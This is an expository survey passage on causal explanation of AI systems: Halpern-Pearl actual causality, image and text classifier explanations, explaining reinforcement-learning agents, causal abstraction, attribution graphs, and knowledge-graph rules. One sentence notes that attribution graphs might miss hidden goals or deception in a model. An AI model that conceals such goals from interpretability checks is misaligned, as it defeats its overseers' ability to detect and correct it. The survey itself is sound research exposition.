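Ana wants to know what caused one particular refusal. Philosophers call this actual causality, as opposed to general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". Lawyers use the but-for test, by which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough. Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition for such cases in 2001 and updated it in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed it again. In all three versions, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

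- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happened.
- AC2: φ would not have happened if X had been different, possibly with some other variables W held fixed.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

The versions differ in what AC2 allows for W. In the 2015 version, W must keep its actual values w, and there must be some other setting x′ for which

[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

The arrows stand for interventions, so the formula means that φ fails when X is set to x′ and W is held at w. The earlier versions also let W take values other than its actual ones. Because this alone would admit too many causes, they add a second part to AC2. When X is set back to x and W has its hypothetical values, φ must still hold, even if any of the remaining variables are reset to their actual values. The 2005 update requires this even when only some of the variables in W are set to their hypothetical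 values.

Ana has I = 1, R = 0 and G = 0. Changing either R or G to 1 gets her approved, so R = 0 and G = 0 are each causes of the refusal. Halpern proves that all three versions agree on but-for causes like these. Her income is not a cause under any version, because removing it never helps her.

Ben has all three advantages, and no single change reverses his approval. Under the 2015 definition, a cause has to include the guarantor and either the income or the record. Under the earlier definitions, each feature is a cause on its own. G = 1 is a cause because Ben's approval would depend on the guarantor if his record were not clean. I = 1 and R = 1 are causes because his approval would depend on each of them if he had no guarantor.

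| | 2001 and 2005 definitions | 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's refusal | {R}, {G} | {R}, {G} |
| Ben's approval | {I}, {R}, {G} | {I, G}, {R, G} |

The right-hand column is identical to the contrastive explanations of the two decisions. If a causal model contains only the inputs and the output, freezing an input at its actual value has no effect, so AC2 and AC3 together require a minimal set of features whose change alters the decision.

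One of Halpern's examples has the same formula as the loan model. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. In fact, A loads the gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. The loan equivalent is an applicant with a steady income and a guarantor but no clean record. The 2001 definition counts A's loading as a cause of death, since it would have mattered if B had shot and C had not. The 2005 update excludes it, because removing only C's shot would have saved the prisoner. The 2015 version excludes it more simply, because the variables in W must keep their actual values and B did not shoot.

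The answer also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose the bank's software records the ground for each approval as "own merits only", "guarantor only" or "both", and approves whenever one of the three holds. All eight decisions stay the same. For Ben, "both" is 1 and the other two are 0. If we freeze "own merits only" at 0 and take away his guarantor, no ground for approval is left, so G = 1 is now a cause by itself even under the 2015 definition. Freezing "guarantor only" at 0 likewise makes his income and his record each a cause by itself. Halpern calls this sensitivity a feature, because a modeller who adds such variables evidently cares how the outcome came about. So two honest explainers with the same program can name different causes.

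Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that structural equations are not enough to determine causality, even once the variables are chosen, and adds information about what is normal. His rule disregards hypothetical situations that are less normal than the actual one. If hardly any applicants have guarantors, Ana's lack of one no longer counts as a cause but her record still does, which is probably what a loan officer would tell her. In the 2015 paper, Halpern concedes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and that the best he can do is show that a definition is useful.

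### The pixels that are enough for a label

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory to programs that label photographs. Its causal model has one yes/no variable per pixel, for whether the pixel is visible or masked, and one output, for whether the label stays the same. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that produces the original label when everything else is masked. The definition builds on *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024), which combines actual causes with a notion of sufficient cause.

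This requirement is weaker than that for an abductive explanation, because it must hold only when the other pixels are set to the mask value, not for every value they could take. If 0 is the mask for the loan model, Ben's explanations are {G} and {I, R}, the same as his abductive ones. But Ana's explanation is the empty set, because the model refuses a fully masked applicant too. Chockler and colleagues point out that this happens whenever a fully masked input gets the same label as the original.

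Finding an exact explanation is intractable, so the tool ReX approximates one. It cuts the image at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier on every combination. A rectangle that is enough by itself gets a responsibility of 1, and two that are needed together get 1/2 each. ReX keeps dividing the responsible rectangles until each has fewer than ten pixels, and averages the scores over many random starting cuts. It then reveals pixels in descending order of score until the original label returns. The number of classifier calls grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

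On standard photo collections the explanations averaged between 3% and 5% of the image, smaller than those of any other tool that treats the classifier as a black box. For a bus partly hidden by a person, a patch around the rear tyre was enough for the label "bus". This helps someone checking the classifier, who may not want it to identify buses by a tyre. An explanation is always sufficient for the label under the chosen mask, but it may not be minimal, and the same photograph can have several. The bus had a second explanation that combined the front tyre with a small piece of the rear one, because the front tyre was not enough by itself. Size measures how little irrelevant material an explanation contains, not whether anyone understands it. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) continues this line of work.

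### The effect of a concept on a text classifier

"Good service" can't be masked in a restaurant review the way pixels can be masked in an image, so Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, had people make the intervention by hand. They asked crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 OpenTable reviews as if one aspect of the meal (the food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different, while keeping everything else the same. The originals and edits together made 15,089 texts. Five other workers checked which aspects each text praised or criticised, and five rated it from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended change.

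Researchers can use the pairs of texts to measure an aspect's effect in both causal models. The change in the workers' star ratings gives the effect on human readers, and the change in a trained classifier's output gives the effect on the program. The classifier here is BERT, a language model fitted to predict the stars.

| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Effect on human ratings | Effect on BERT's ratings |
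|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 stars | 1.90 stars |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The four aspects have the same order in both columns, and Abraham and colleagues consider the columns well aligned, but the classifier reacts to service about 45% more strongly than people do. A restaurant owner would want the figure for people, while someone auditing the classifier would want the classifier's own.

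CEBaB's main purpose is to test explanation methods. Each method estimates how the classifier's output would change if an aspect of a review changed, and the score is the distance between that estimate and the real change. Most methods could not beat a simple baseline, which looks for another real review with the desired combination of aspects and uses the classifier's output on that review. One method, INLP, tied with the baseline on the direction of the effects.

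The comparison slightly favored the baseline, which received the direction of the edit and a prediction of every aspect in the text. Several competing methods, including TCAV, received neither. INLP also lacked this information, though, so its absence can't fully explain the others' results. The benchmark is far stricter than asking readers whether an explanation looks right, but it covers only one task and old models, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

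### Why an agent acted

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and the reward may come long after the action. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) explained an agent that plays StarCraft II, a game of building and fighting. They drew a causal graph of nine game variables by hand and labelled its arrows with the agent's actions. They then used recorded play to fit the equations relating the variables.

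The program answers "why did you do that?" by following the arrows from the action to the reward and reporting the first and last links of the chain. It answers "why not?" by tracing a second chain from the alternative action and reporting how the two chains differ. For example, when the question is why the agent did not build barracks, the program's answer is that supply depots are more desirable at this point, given the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

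In the experiment, 120 people in four equal groups watched clips of the game and then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong answer earned none.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables relevant to the action | 8.97 |
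| None | 8.53 |

The plain causal chain did significantly better than the relevant variables (p = 0.034) or no explanation (p = 0.006). A participant who always chose "I don't know" would have scored 8, so people who had only watched the game learned very little about the agent. The explanations had no significant effect on trust.

The result is good evidence of simulatability but weaker evidence of faithfulness. The graph is a causal model of how actions affect the game, and the agent's network may contain nothing that corresponds to "more supply depots, in order to destroy units".

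*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) states that its graphs are surrogates for an agent's behaviour and do not recover its internal reasoning. Researchers who want to recover that reasoning have to draw causal diagrams of the network's own computation. CausalXRL learns the arrows in its graphs from recorded play. For the strategy game MicroRTS, experts chose the variables, which are counts of each type of unit. For every pair of variables, the method estimates how one affects the next change in the other, with the rest held constant, and draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimates have the same sign.

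In a simplified version of MicroRTS, the learned graph predicted the agent's actions with 86.0% accuracy, against 80.3% for a decision tree. On the much simpler task of balancing a pole, the decision tree was more accurate, at 94.1% against 91.4%. Eight experienced players answered questions about what would happen next in a game. They got all eight right with the causal graph, and four of eight with SHAP scores and a view of earlier moves. Zhang and colleagues rightly call this test exploratory. One player was confused by a loop in which two types of unit each reduced the other, until the experimenter explained that it showed a trade-off in production. Halpern's definitions assume a graph without loops, so they could not be applied to this one as it stands.

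### How much causal detail people want

In the StarCraft experiment, people predicted the agent's actions about as well with the plain chain as with the detailed one (p = 0.735). In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) directly studied the effect of detail in explanations, using a system that applies hand-written logical rules to reach conclusions, such as that a ship is fishing illegally or a blizzard is coming. They shortened its explanations in three ways: cutting repetitions and trivial logical steps, cutting the general rules that connect facts to a conclusion, and cutting background facts. They recruited 123 people online and analysed the answers of 111, who compared pairs of explanations and rated them on seven-point scales.

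People usually preferred the longer version. Explanations with all three cuts scored 4.90 for completeness, compared with 6.39 for those with only the repetitions removed. Many participants wrote that the general rules helped them see how the facts were connected. Opinions on background facts were mixed. Humidity levels helped some readers understand a forecast of thunderstorm asthma, but stating that 35 degrees is more than 25 was unnecessary.

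Restoring the repetitions did little good, and 65% of those who saw that comparison said the fullest version added nothing helpful. Blom and colleagues report no significant difference between the two versions on any question. But their appendix gives p = 0.018 in favour of the fullest version for both detail and completeness, so it isn't clear that people disliked it. Five defence experts also complained about repetition.

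This seems to conflict with Miller's finding that people are content with one or two causes. The method may explain part of the difference, since readers who see two versions side by side and rate their completeness are likely to favour the longer one. The ratings also measure only preference, and nobody had to use the explanations to make a decision. The participants mostly asked for the links between causes, which a list of one or two causes can leave out.

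### Where the graph comes from

A causal explanation requires an accurate causal graph, and Madumal and colleagues acknowledge this requirement as a weakness of their method. They argue that people can specify the direction of causes by hand much more easily than a full model of the environment, and can check it against data. That is plausible for nine variables in a game with known rules, but less plausible for a labour market.

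Another approach is to learn the graph. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) does this without prior knowledge of the causal structure. CausalXRL learned the graph for the simplified MicroRTS in half a second, while two standard algorithms took 7 and 21 seconds, but it still assumes that the recorded variables include everything relevant. Zhang and colleagues had to add elapsed time as a variable, because otherwise events that merely happen at the same stage of a game could look like cause and effect. Without a column for jobs in the bank's data, the method would make the same kind of mistake. It would wrongly conclude that a clean record raises repayment by 24 percentage points, and add an arrow from one to the other.

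Causal direction is easier to establish for the program itself, because anyone who can run a classifier can change its inputs and watch the output. Chockler and colleagues add that treating pixels as causally independent is accurate for images as well as convenient. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, but covering one does not change the others, just as a person standing in front of a bus does not alter the rest of the photograph. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption may fail for models that work with learned concepts. It also fails for a loan applicant's features when the question is what she should do, because changing her job would also change other things in her file.

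## Causal diagrams of the computation inside a neural network

Researchers can change a neural network's inputs, and they can also read and overwrite any number it computes in the middle of a run. This lets them test a causal diagram of the network's own computation. The StarCraft and MicroRTS graphs were not presented as diagrams of a network's computation.

A diagram with one node for every number in the network's computation would be exact but unreadable, so researchers look for a much smaller diagram that still predicts the effects of interventions. Some start from a readable algorithm and look for it in the network, while others start from the network and draw a graph of the parts that were active.

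### Swapping a value between two runs

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) sets a standard for the first approach, causal abstraction. By this standard, a readable algorithm, written as a structural causal model, explains a network if each variable in the algorithm matches some part of the network, and if changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part.

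Their example is a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. Suppose it first computes a + b, stores the result at some location L, and then adds c. An interchange intervention tests this by copying a value from one run into another:

1. Run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the numbers at L.
2. Run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and overwrite L with the recorded numbers.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm. The sum a + b becomes 9 and c is still 3, so the output should be 12 instead of 6.

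If the network also outputs 12, the hypothesis has passed one test. Other hypotheses would have passed it too, because each source number is exactly 3 more than the base number, and so copying the sum of any two adds 6. A different source input separates them:

| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (0, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 8 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + c | 12 | 11 |
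| a + b + c | 15 | 14 |
| nothing that the output depends on | 6 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require a match for every pair of inputs. Few real networks achieve this, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that answers all four of its possible inputs correctly but scores only 81.25%. The 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two internal variables to swap make 32 tests, and the network fails six.

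The measure can also distinguish between programs that give the same outputs. For example, the loan model that computes 0.9I + 1.4R + 2.3G and approves at 2 or more can be compared with the algorithm "approve anyone who qualifies alone or has a guarantor". The model's partial sum 0.9I + 1.4R matches "qualifies alone", and the model and the algorithm agree on all 64 swaps. If a program instead looks up the decision in a stored table of eight rows, its only intermediate value is a row number. Copying Ana's row number into the run of someone whose only advantage is a guarantor makes this program refuse, while the algorithm still approves that person.

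### Searching for the matching part

Geiger and colleagues searched two networks for signs of a particular algorithm by trying candidate locations one after another. The networks classify how one sentence relates to another, for example whether "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The algorithm compares matching phrases first and then combines the results. A network based on the language model BERT, which was right on 88% of test items, partly followed this structure. A simpler network that was right on 46% showed no sign of it.

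Researchers had often relied instead on probes, which are small models trained to read a piece of information out of a network's activations. A probe can find information that the network never uses. An interchange intervention at that location shows that the information is unused, because the output does not change.

Copying whole neurons from one run to another fails to isolate a value that the network spreads over several of them. Suppose one neuron holds (a + b) + 2c, another holds 2(a + b) − c, and the output is three fifths of the first plus one fifth of the second, which equals a + b + c. For the base input (1, 2, 3) the neurons hold 9 and 3, and for the source input (4, 5, 6) they hold 21 and 12. Replacing a + b in the base with its source value should give 9 + 3 = 12, but copying only the first neuron gives 13.2, and copying only the second gives 7.8. The first neuron plus twice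 the second is always 5(a + b), and twice the first minus the second is always 5c. If we copy the first combination from the source and keep the second at its base value, both neurons become 15 and the output is 12.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns such combinations. It rotates the space of activations, swaps some of the new coordinates between runs, and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation so that the network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's as often as possible, and researchers then measure accuracy on new pairs of inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the general theory, which also covers chains of swaps in which one run supplies a value for the next. *CAuSE* uses interchange interventions for classifiers that take both images and text.

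### How much the mapping can hide

A rotation is a simple mapping between network and algorithm, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows far more complicated ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under some assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that each layer can still lead to every possible output.

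This can happen with the loan program that uses a stored table. A mapping could split the row number into one part for income and record and another for the guarantor, swap the first part between two applicants, and combine the parts into a new row number. The program's output after every swap would then match the "qualifies alone" algorithm. But the program still only looks up rows, so the algorithm's structure comes from the mapping.

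Sutter and colleagues then showed that a computer can learn such mappings in practice. Their language task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" after an opening that mentions Juana and Kristi. The algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the right one. They used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task, but a flexible non-linear mapping aligned the algorithm with them too. It even reached 100% accuracy on untrained models with random parameters.

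This is strong evidence against accepting a high score from an unrestricted mapping, but weaker evidence against the scores most studies report, because those studies use linear mappings. In the same experiments, a linear mapping came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and its accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance did. The non-linear mapping also failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training, so testing on new material catches at least some false matches.

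Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to use linear mappings when they have reason to believe the network stores the relevant information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for that belief, as it reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do so. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts the mapping further, to linear maps that cannot magnify an activation. All these restrictions rest on an assumption about how networks store information, which a high score doesn't confirm.

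Linear mappings can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that correctly continues "the man next to the counter" with "is", and add a neuron that records the subject's gender but connects to nothing later in the model. Suppose this neuron holds −3 for a man and +3 for a woman. Another direction in the activations holds −1 for a singular subject and makes the verb plural if it becomes positive. A linear mapping can treat the sum of the two numbers as one feature and their difference (gender minus number) as another. If we copy the sum from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, it changes from −4 to 2 while the difference stays at −2. The gender neuron is now 0 and the number direction is 2, so the model continues with "are", and gender seems to control the verb although the model never used the gender neuron.

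Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found such features in trained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a faithful feature must match the algorithm under intervention, but that such a match does not prove that a feature is faithful. Researchers disagree about how serious such cases are. Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion in 2024, and Wu and colleagues replied that using normally inactive directions does not necessarily make an intervention wrong. That reply is less convincing for parasite features, because they join two unrelated concepts.

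A perfect score may also not show which part of the network represents which variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that two models can agree under all corresponding interventions while this remains unclear. To find out, a researcher has to assign separate parts of the network to separate variables and test the assignment.

### Attribution graphs

Causal abstraction requires a candidate algorithm to test, and nobody has one for most of what a language model does. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic, describes a way to draw a diagram without a prior hypothesis. The diagram is called an attribution graph.

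Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLPs process it at each position. A single MLP neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so a graph of neurons would be hard to read. The researchers therefore train a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose units they call features. They train it to reproduce the MLPs' outputs, with a penalty for having many features active at once. People then name each feature by reading the texts in which it is most active. Sparse autoencoders, a related tool, also break activations into a few active features, and *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes their goal as finding a causal abstraction of the network.

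The substitute is far from exact. The best substitute for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features and chose the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original in 50% of cases. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so that easy cases did not inflate the figure. To study one prompt, the researchers add "error nodes" that make up the difference between the substitute and the original, and hold the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The substitute's output then matches the original's exactly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.

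With attention held fixed, each feature's total input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. An edge from a source s to a target t has the value

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all the direct linear routes between them. For example, if a feature for Texas has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", the edge is 2. If the other edges into that feature add up to 3, Texas supplies 2 of its total input of 5.

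Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm ignores the signs of the edges and rescales them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. It then measures a node's influence on the output by multiplying the edges along each path between them and adding up the products. If a node supplies 20% of the output's input directly, and 40% of the input to a second node that supplies half of the output's input, the first node's influence is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. The algorithm drops nodes and edges with little influence. The default settings typically remove nine tenths of the nodes and lose 20% of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group similar features by hand into "supernodes".

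### Dallas, Texas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known attribution graph. It applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital, or used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

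In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital". Texas and "say a capital" together promote "say Austin", and both also promote the answer directly. Besides this two-step route, the graph has direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers then tested these connections in the original model. They suppressed one group of features at a time, by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, and observed the others:

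| Group suppressed | Effect on other features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes | capitals of other states |
| Capital | "say a capital" weakens, Texas hardly changes | |
| "Say a capital" | | words that are not capitals |

As a test, Lindsey and colleagues ran a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They sometimes had to activate features for places other than US states more strongly, which they take as a sign that those features fit less naturally into the same mechanism.

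The swap resembles an interchange intervention but is less strict. An interchange intervention copies the exact value the network produced on the source input. Here the researchers chose how strongly to suppress and activate the features, and a strong enough intervention may change the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. The result is still hard to explain if the model relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

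The method can also find algorithms that would be hard to guess from the output. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features computes the last digit while others estimate the sum. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column and kept the tens digit. But when they suppressed the features for a 9, it answered 91, not the 92 that the same pattern would give.

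### Yield and labour

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, without a formal criterion, and the cases they published are the successes. They say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

A trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours. Testing that picture by intervention takes longer, as does learning to read the graphs. In *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a researcher describes spending several days annotating printed activations by hand before trying to automate the work. Anthropic has open-sourced its tools, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group including researchers from Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have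 replicated and extended the method.

Better tools make a graph easier to produce, but someone still has to interpret it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that this kind of explanation does not scale to models that people use billions of times a day. It presents natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English, as an attempt to avoid this manual work.

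### Whether the substitute describes the original

An attribution graph shows how the substitute model reached the answer. Šekrst and Geld object that matching outputs cannot show that two models share a mechanism. The stored table, for example, matches the loan formula's outputs without computing the formula. They accept the Dallas experiment as the best available standard, because the original model answered "Sacramento" and could have answered something else. But they think the experiment reduces the problem without removing it, because the features that the researchers manipulated still came from the transcoder.

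Ameisen and colleagues measured the gap between the substitute and the original on the 18-layer model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original. When they made the same changes in the substitute and the original, the resulting changes one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The differences grew considerably over further layers, so short steps in a graph deserve more trust than long chains.

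Some of the gap between the substitute and the original model comes from making the diagram easier to read. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a substitute with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. The merged path is easier to read, but it hides a loop in which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other, and the original model may well contain that loop.

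A larger omission is how the model computes its attention patterns. The graphs take these patterns as given, so they show what information moved from one position to another but not why. When asked what year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but left out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues had to investigate further to find features that respond to the correct answer. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though an answer can depend on a feature having been switched off.

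These gaps matter most when someone is checking a model for hidden goals or deception. Lindsey and colleagues write that their method might catch such a problem but would quite likely miss it, so a search that finds nothing is only modest evidence that the model is safe.

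## Knowledge graphs as explanations

A knowledge graph uses names that people already know, whereas the features in an attribution graph have no names until someone inspects them. Each triple in a knowledge graph, such as (Turin, city of, Italy), is drawn as an arrow between two nodes.

An ontology defines the kinds of things in a graph and how its relations behave. Confalonieri and Guizzardi use a university as their example in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*. In this example, every researcher is a person with a PhD, and every professor is a researcher. Collaboration is always mutual, but two people can't supervise each other. A program given the fact "Mike is a professor" can conclude that Mike has a PhD, and it can report a contradiction if the graph shows Mike and Bob supervising each other.

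### A score without a reason

Large knowledge graphs are incomplete, so researchers train models to predict missing facts. A model receives a question such as (Emma, nationality, ?) and scores every entity in the graph as a possible answer. The rank of an answer is 1 plus the number of entities with higher scores, not counting any that the graph already lists as correct.

Most models for this task are embedding models, which represent each entity and relation as a list of numbers, or vector. TransE, one of the simplest, adds the relation's vector to the subject's and ranks entities by how close their vectors are to the sum. Suppose Emma is (1, 2) and "nationality" is (3, −1), so their sum is (4, 1). If Italy is (4, 2) and France is (2, 5), Italy's coordinates differ from the sum by a total of 1 and France's by a total of 6, so Italy ranks higher.

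This calculation does not explicitly use Emma's birthplace. Training adjusted all the vectors together until the known facts scored well, so her two numbers reflect everything the graph contains about her at once.

### Mining rules

A rule-mining program looks for patterns in the facts themselves. One candidate is

born in(x, y) ∧ city of(y, z) ⇒ nationality(x, z)

which predicts that someone born in a city of country z has nationality z. Here is a small invented graph:

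| Person | Birthplace | Country of birthplace | Recorded nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Lyon | France | France |
| Bruno | Turin | Italy | Italy |
| Chloé | Lyon | France | France |
| David | Lyon | France | Canada |
| Emma | Turin | Italy | missing |
| Farid | missing | | Italy |
| Greta | missing | | France |

AMIE, a widely used rule miner, counts how many of such a rule's predictions the graph confirms. This count, called the rule's support, is 3 here (Ada, Bruno and Chloé). The rule's head coverage is 3/6, because the graph contains six nationality facts. Its standard confidence is 3/5, because its conditions hold for five people.

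Emma counts against the rule just as David does, although nothing in the graph contradicts the prediction for her. AMIE therefore offers another version of confidence that leaves out people with no recorded nationality, which gives 3/4. This version assumes the graph lists all of David's nationalities, so it would wrongly count him against the rule if he were also French.

AnyBURL, another rule miner, samples a path such as Ada to Lyon to France, notes that the graph also links Ada directly to France, and replaces the names with variables to form a rule. The rule's confidence is the fraction of its predictions that are correct, much like precision in Anchors. When the rule predicts that Emma is Italian, the explanation is the two facts that met its conditions: she was born in Turin, and Turin is a city in Italy. These facts produced the answer if the program predicts with rules, but an embedding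 model might reach the same answer another way.

### Turning rules into sentences

Mined rules are hard to read, partly because of labels such as /travel/accommodation/price_range, which Freebase, a large public graph, uses for a hotel's price level. In *Rule2Text*, Shirvani-Mahdavi, Wingfield and colleagues (2025) asked language models to put such rules into English. They used AMIE to mine rules from FB15k-237, a benchmark of about 310,000 Freebase triples, and from two versions of Freebase with 125 million and 134 million triples. A longer paper by Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li (2025), also called *Rule2Text*, adds a biomedical graph that yielded 145,114 rules.

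Three annotators rated explanations of 100 rules from the two large Freebase versions for correctness and clarity, on scales from 1 to 5. Correctness meant including every part of the rule in the right logical order, and clarity meant being easy to read.

| Model and prompt | Correctness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, basic prompt | 3.94 | 4.12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with variable types | 4.21 | 4.19 |
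| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with types and step-by-step reasoning | 4.28 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o mini, with types and step-by-step reasoning | 4.45 | 4.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with types and step-by-step reasoning | 4.67 | 4.70 |

A variable's type specifies what the variable stands for, such as a sports championship event. Giving the language model these types improved the correctness of its explanations much more than their clarity. It also slightly increased the number of invented relations, from 0.09 to 0.13 per explanation.

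Complex rules led to more errors. With the basic prompt, correctness was 4.22 for rules made of two triples and 3.78 for rules made of three. Rules with merged relations scored lowest, at 3.63. Freebase uses an extra node to record events with several participants, and one of the datasets replaces the two edges through that node with a single edge that has a long double label. Adding variable types to the prompt raised this score only to 3.88, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 4.63. All three models are now old, so newer models may have little trouble with merged labels. The ratings don't cover rules with more than three triples, because AMIE's settings excluded them.

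When a graph does not record types, Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li had the language model infer them from three random examples of each rule. This usually worked, with an average correctness of 4.53. But in one case all three examples came from tennis, and the model restricted a rule about professional athletes to tennis players.

The annotators compared each sentence with its rule, so their ratings don't show whether the rule explains any model's prediction. The sentences can also make a rule sound more reliable than it is. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "Luxury resorts are in the high-end price range" without indicating how many exceptions there are. AMIE's default settings accept rules with a confidence of only 0.1.

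### Removing facts and retraining

To find out which facts an embedding model relied on, a researcher can delete some from the training data and train the model again. Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, describe how Kelpie, a method from 2022, makes this affordable. For the prediction that Emma is Italian, it works as follows:

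1. Kelpie collects the facts about Emma and keeps the 10 to 30 that lie closest to Italy in the graph.
2. It removes one fact and retrains only the part of the model around Emma, leaving the other vectors frozen.
3. It measures how many places Italy drops in the ranking.
4. If no single fact has a large enough effect, it tries pairs, then sets of three and four.

Suppose the graph also records that Emma speaks Italian, and the retrained model gives these invented results:

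| Facts removed | Rank of Italy |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| born in Turin | 1 |
| speaks Italian | 2 |
| both | 9 |

Her birthplace seems irrelevant unless her language is removed too. The same happened with Ben's loan, where no single change reversed the approval. Kelpie can find such pairs, but it starts with those whose individual effects have the largest sum. If either of two facts is enough to fully support the prediction, removing just one would have no effect, so Kelpie would test that pair late.

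Kelpie can also test whether facts are sufficient for a prediction. It picks other entities for which the model doesn't rank Italy first, gives them Emma's facts, retrains, and checks whether Italy rises in their rankings. The published tests used ten such entities, less than 0.1% of those in FB15k-237. Because Kelpie transfers only facts about the subject, it can't return a whole path. In an example from Lonardi and colleagues, Paris is in Île-de-France, Île-de-France is in France, and France is in Europe. Together these facts explain why Paris is in Europe, but Kelpie would return only the first.

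Other methods save more computation. CRIAGE and Data Poisoning, both from 2019, use the model's derivatives to estimate the effect of a fact without retraining. *GRAINSACK* (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, 2025) describes a successor called Kelpie++, which summarises the graph first to leave fewer candidates to test.

### Extracting a connected piece of the graph

Some newer models, called path-reasoning graph neural networks, read the graph every time they answer a question. They start at the entity in the question and pass information along the edges, so an explainer can remove edges and rerun the model without retraining it. *RAW-Explainer* (Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah, 2025) uses this to search for a small subgraph that is enough for the model to give the right answer.

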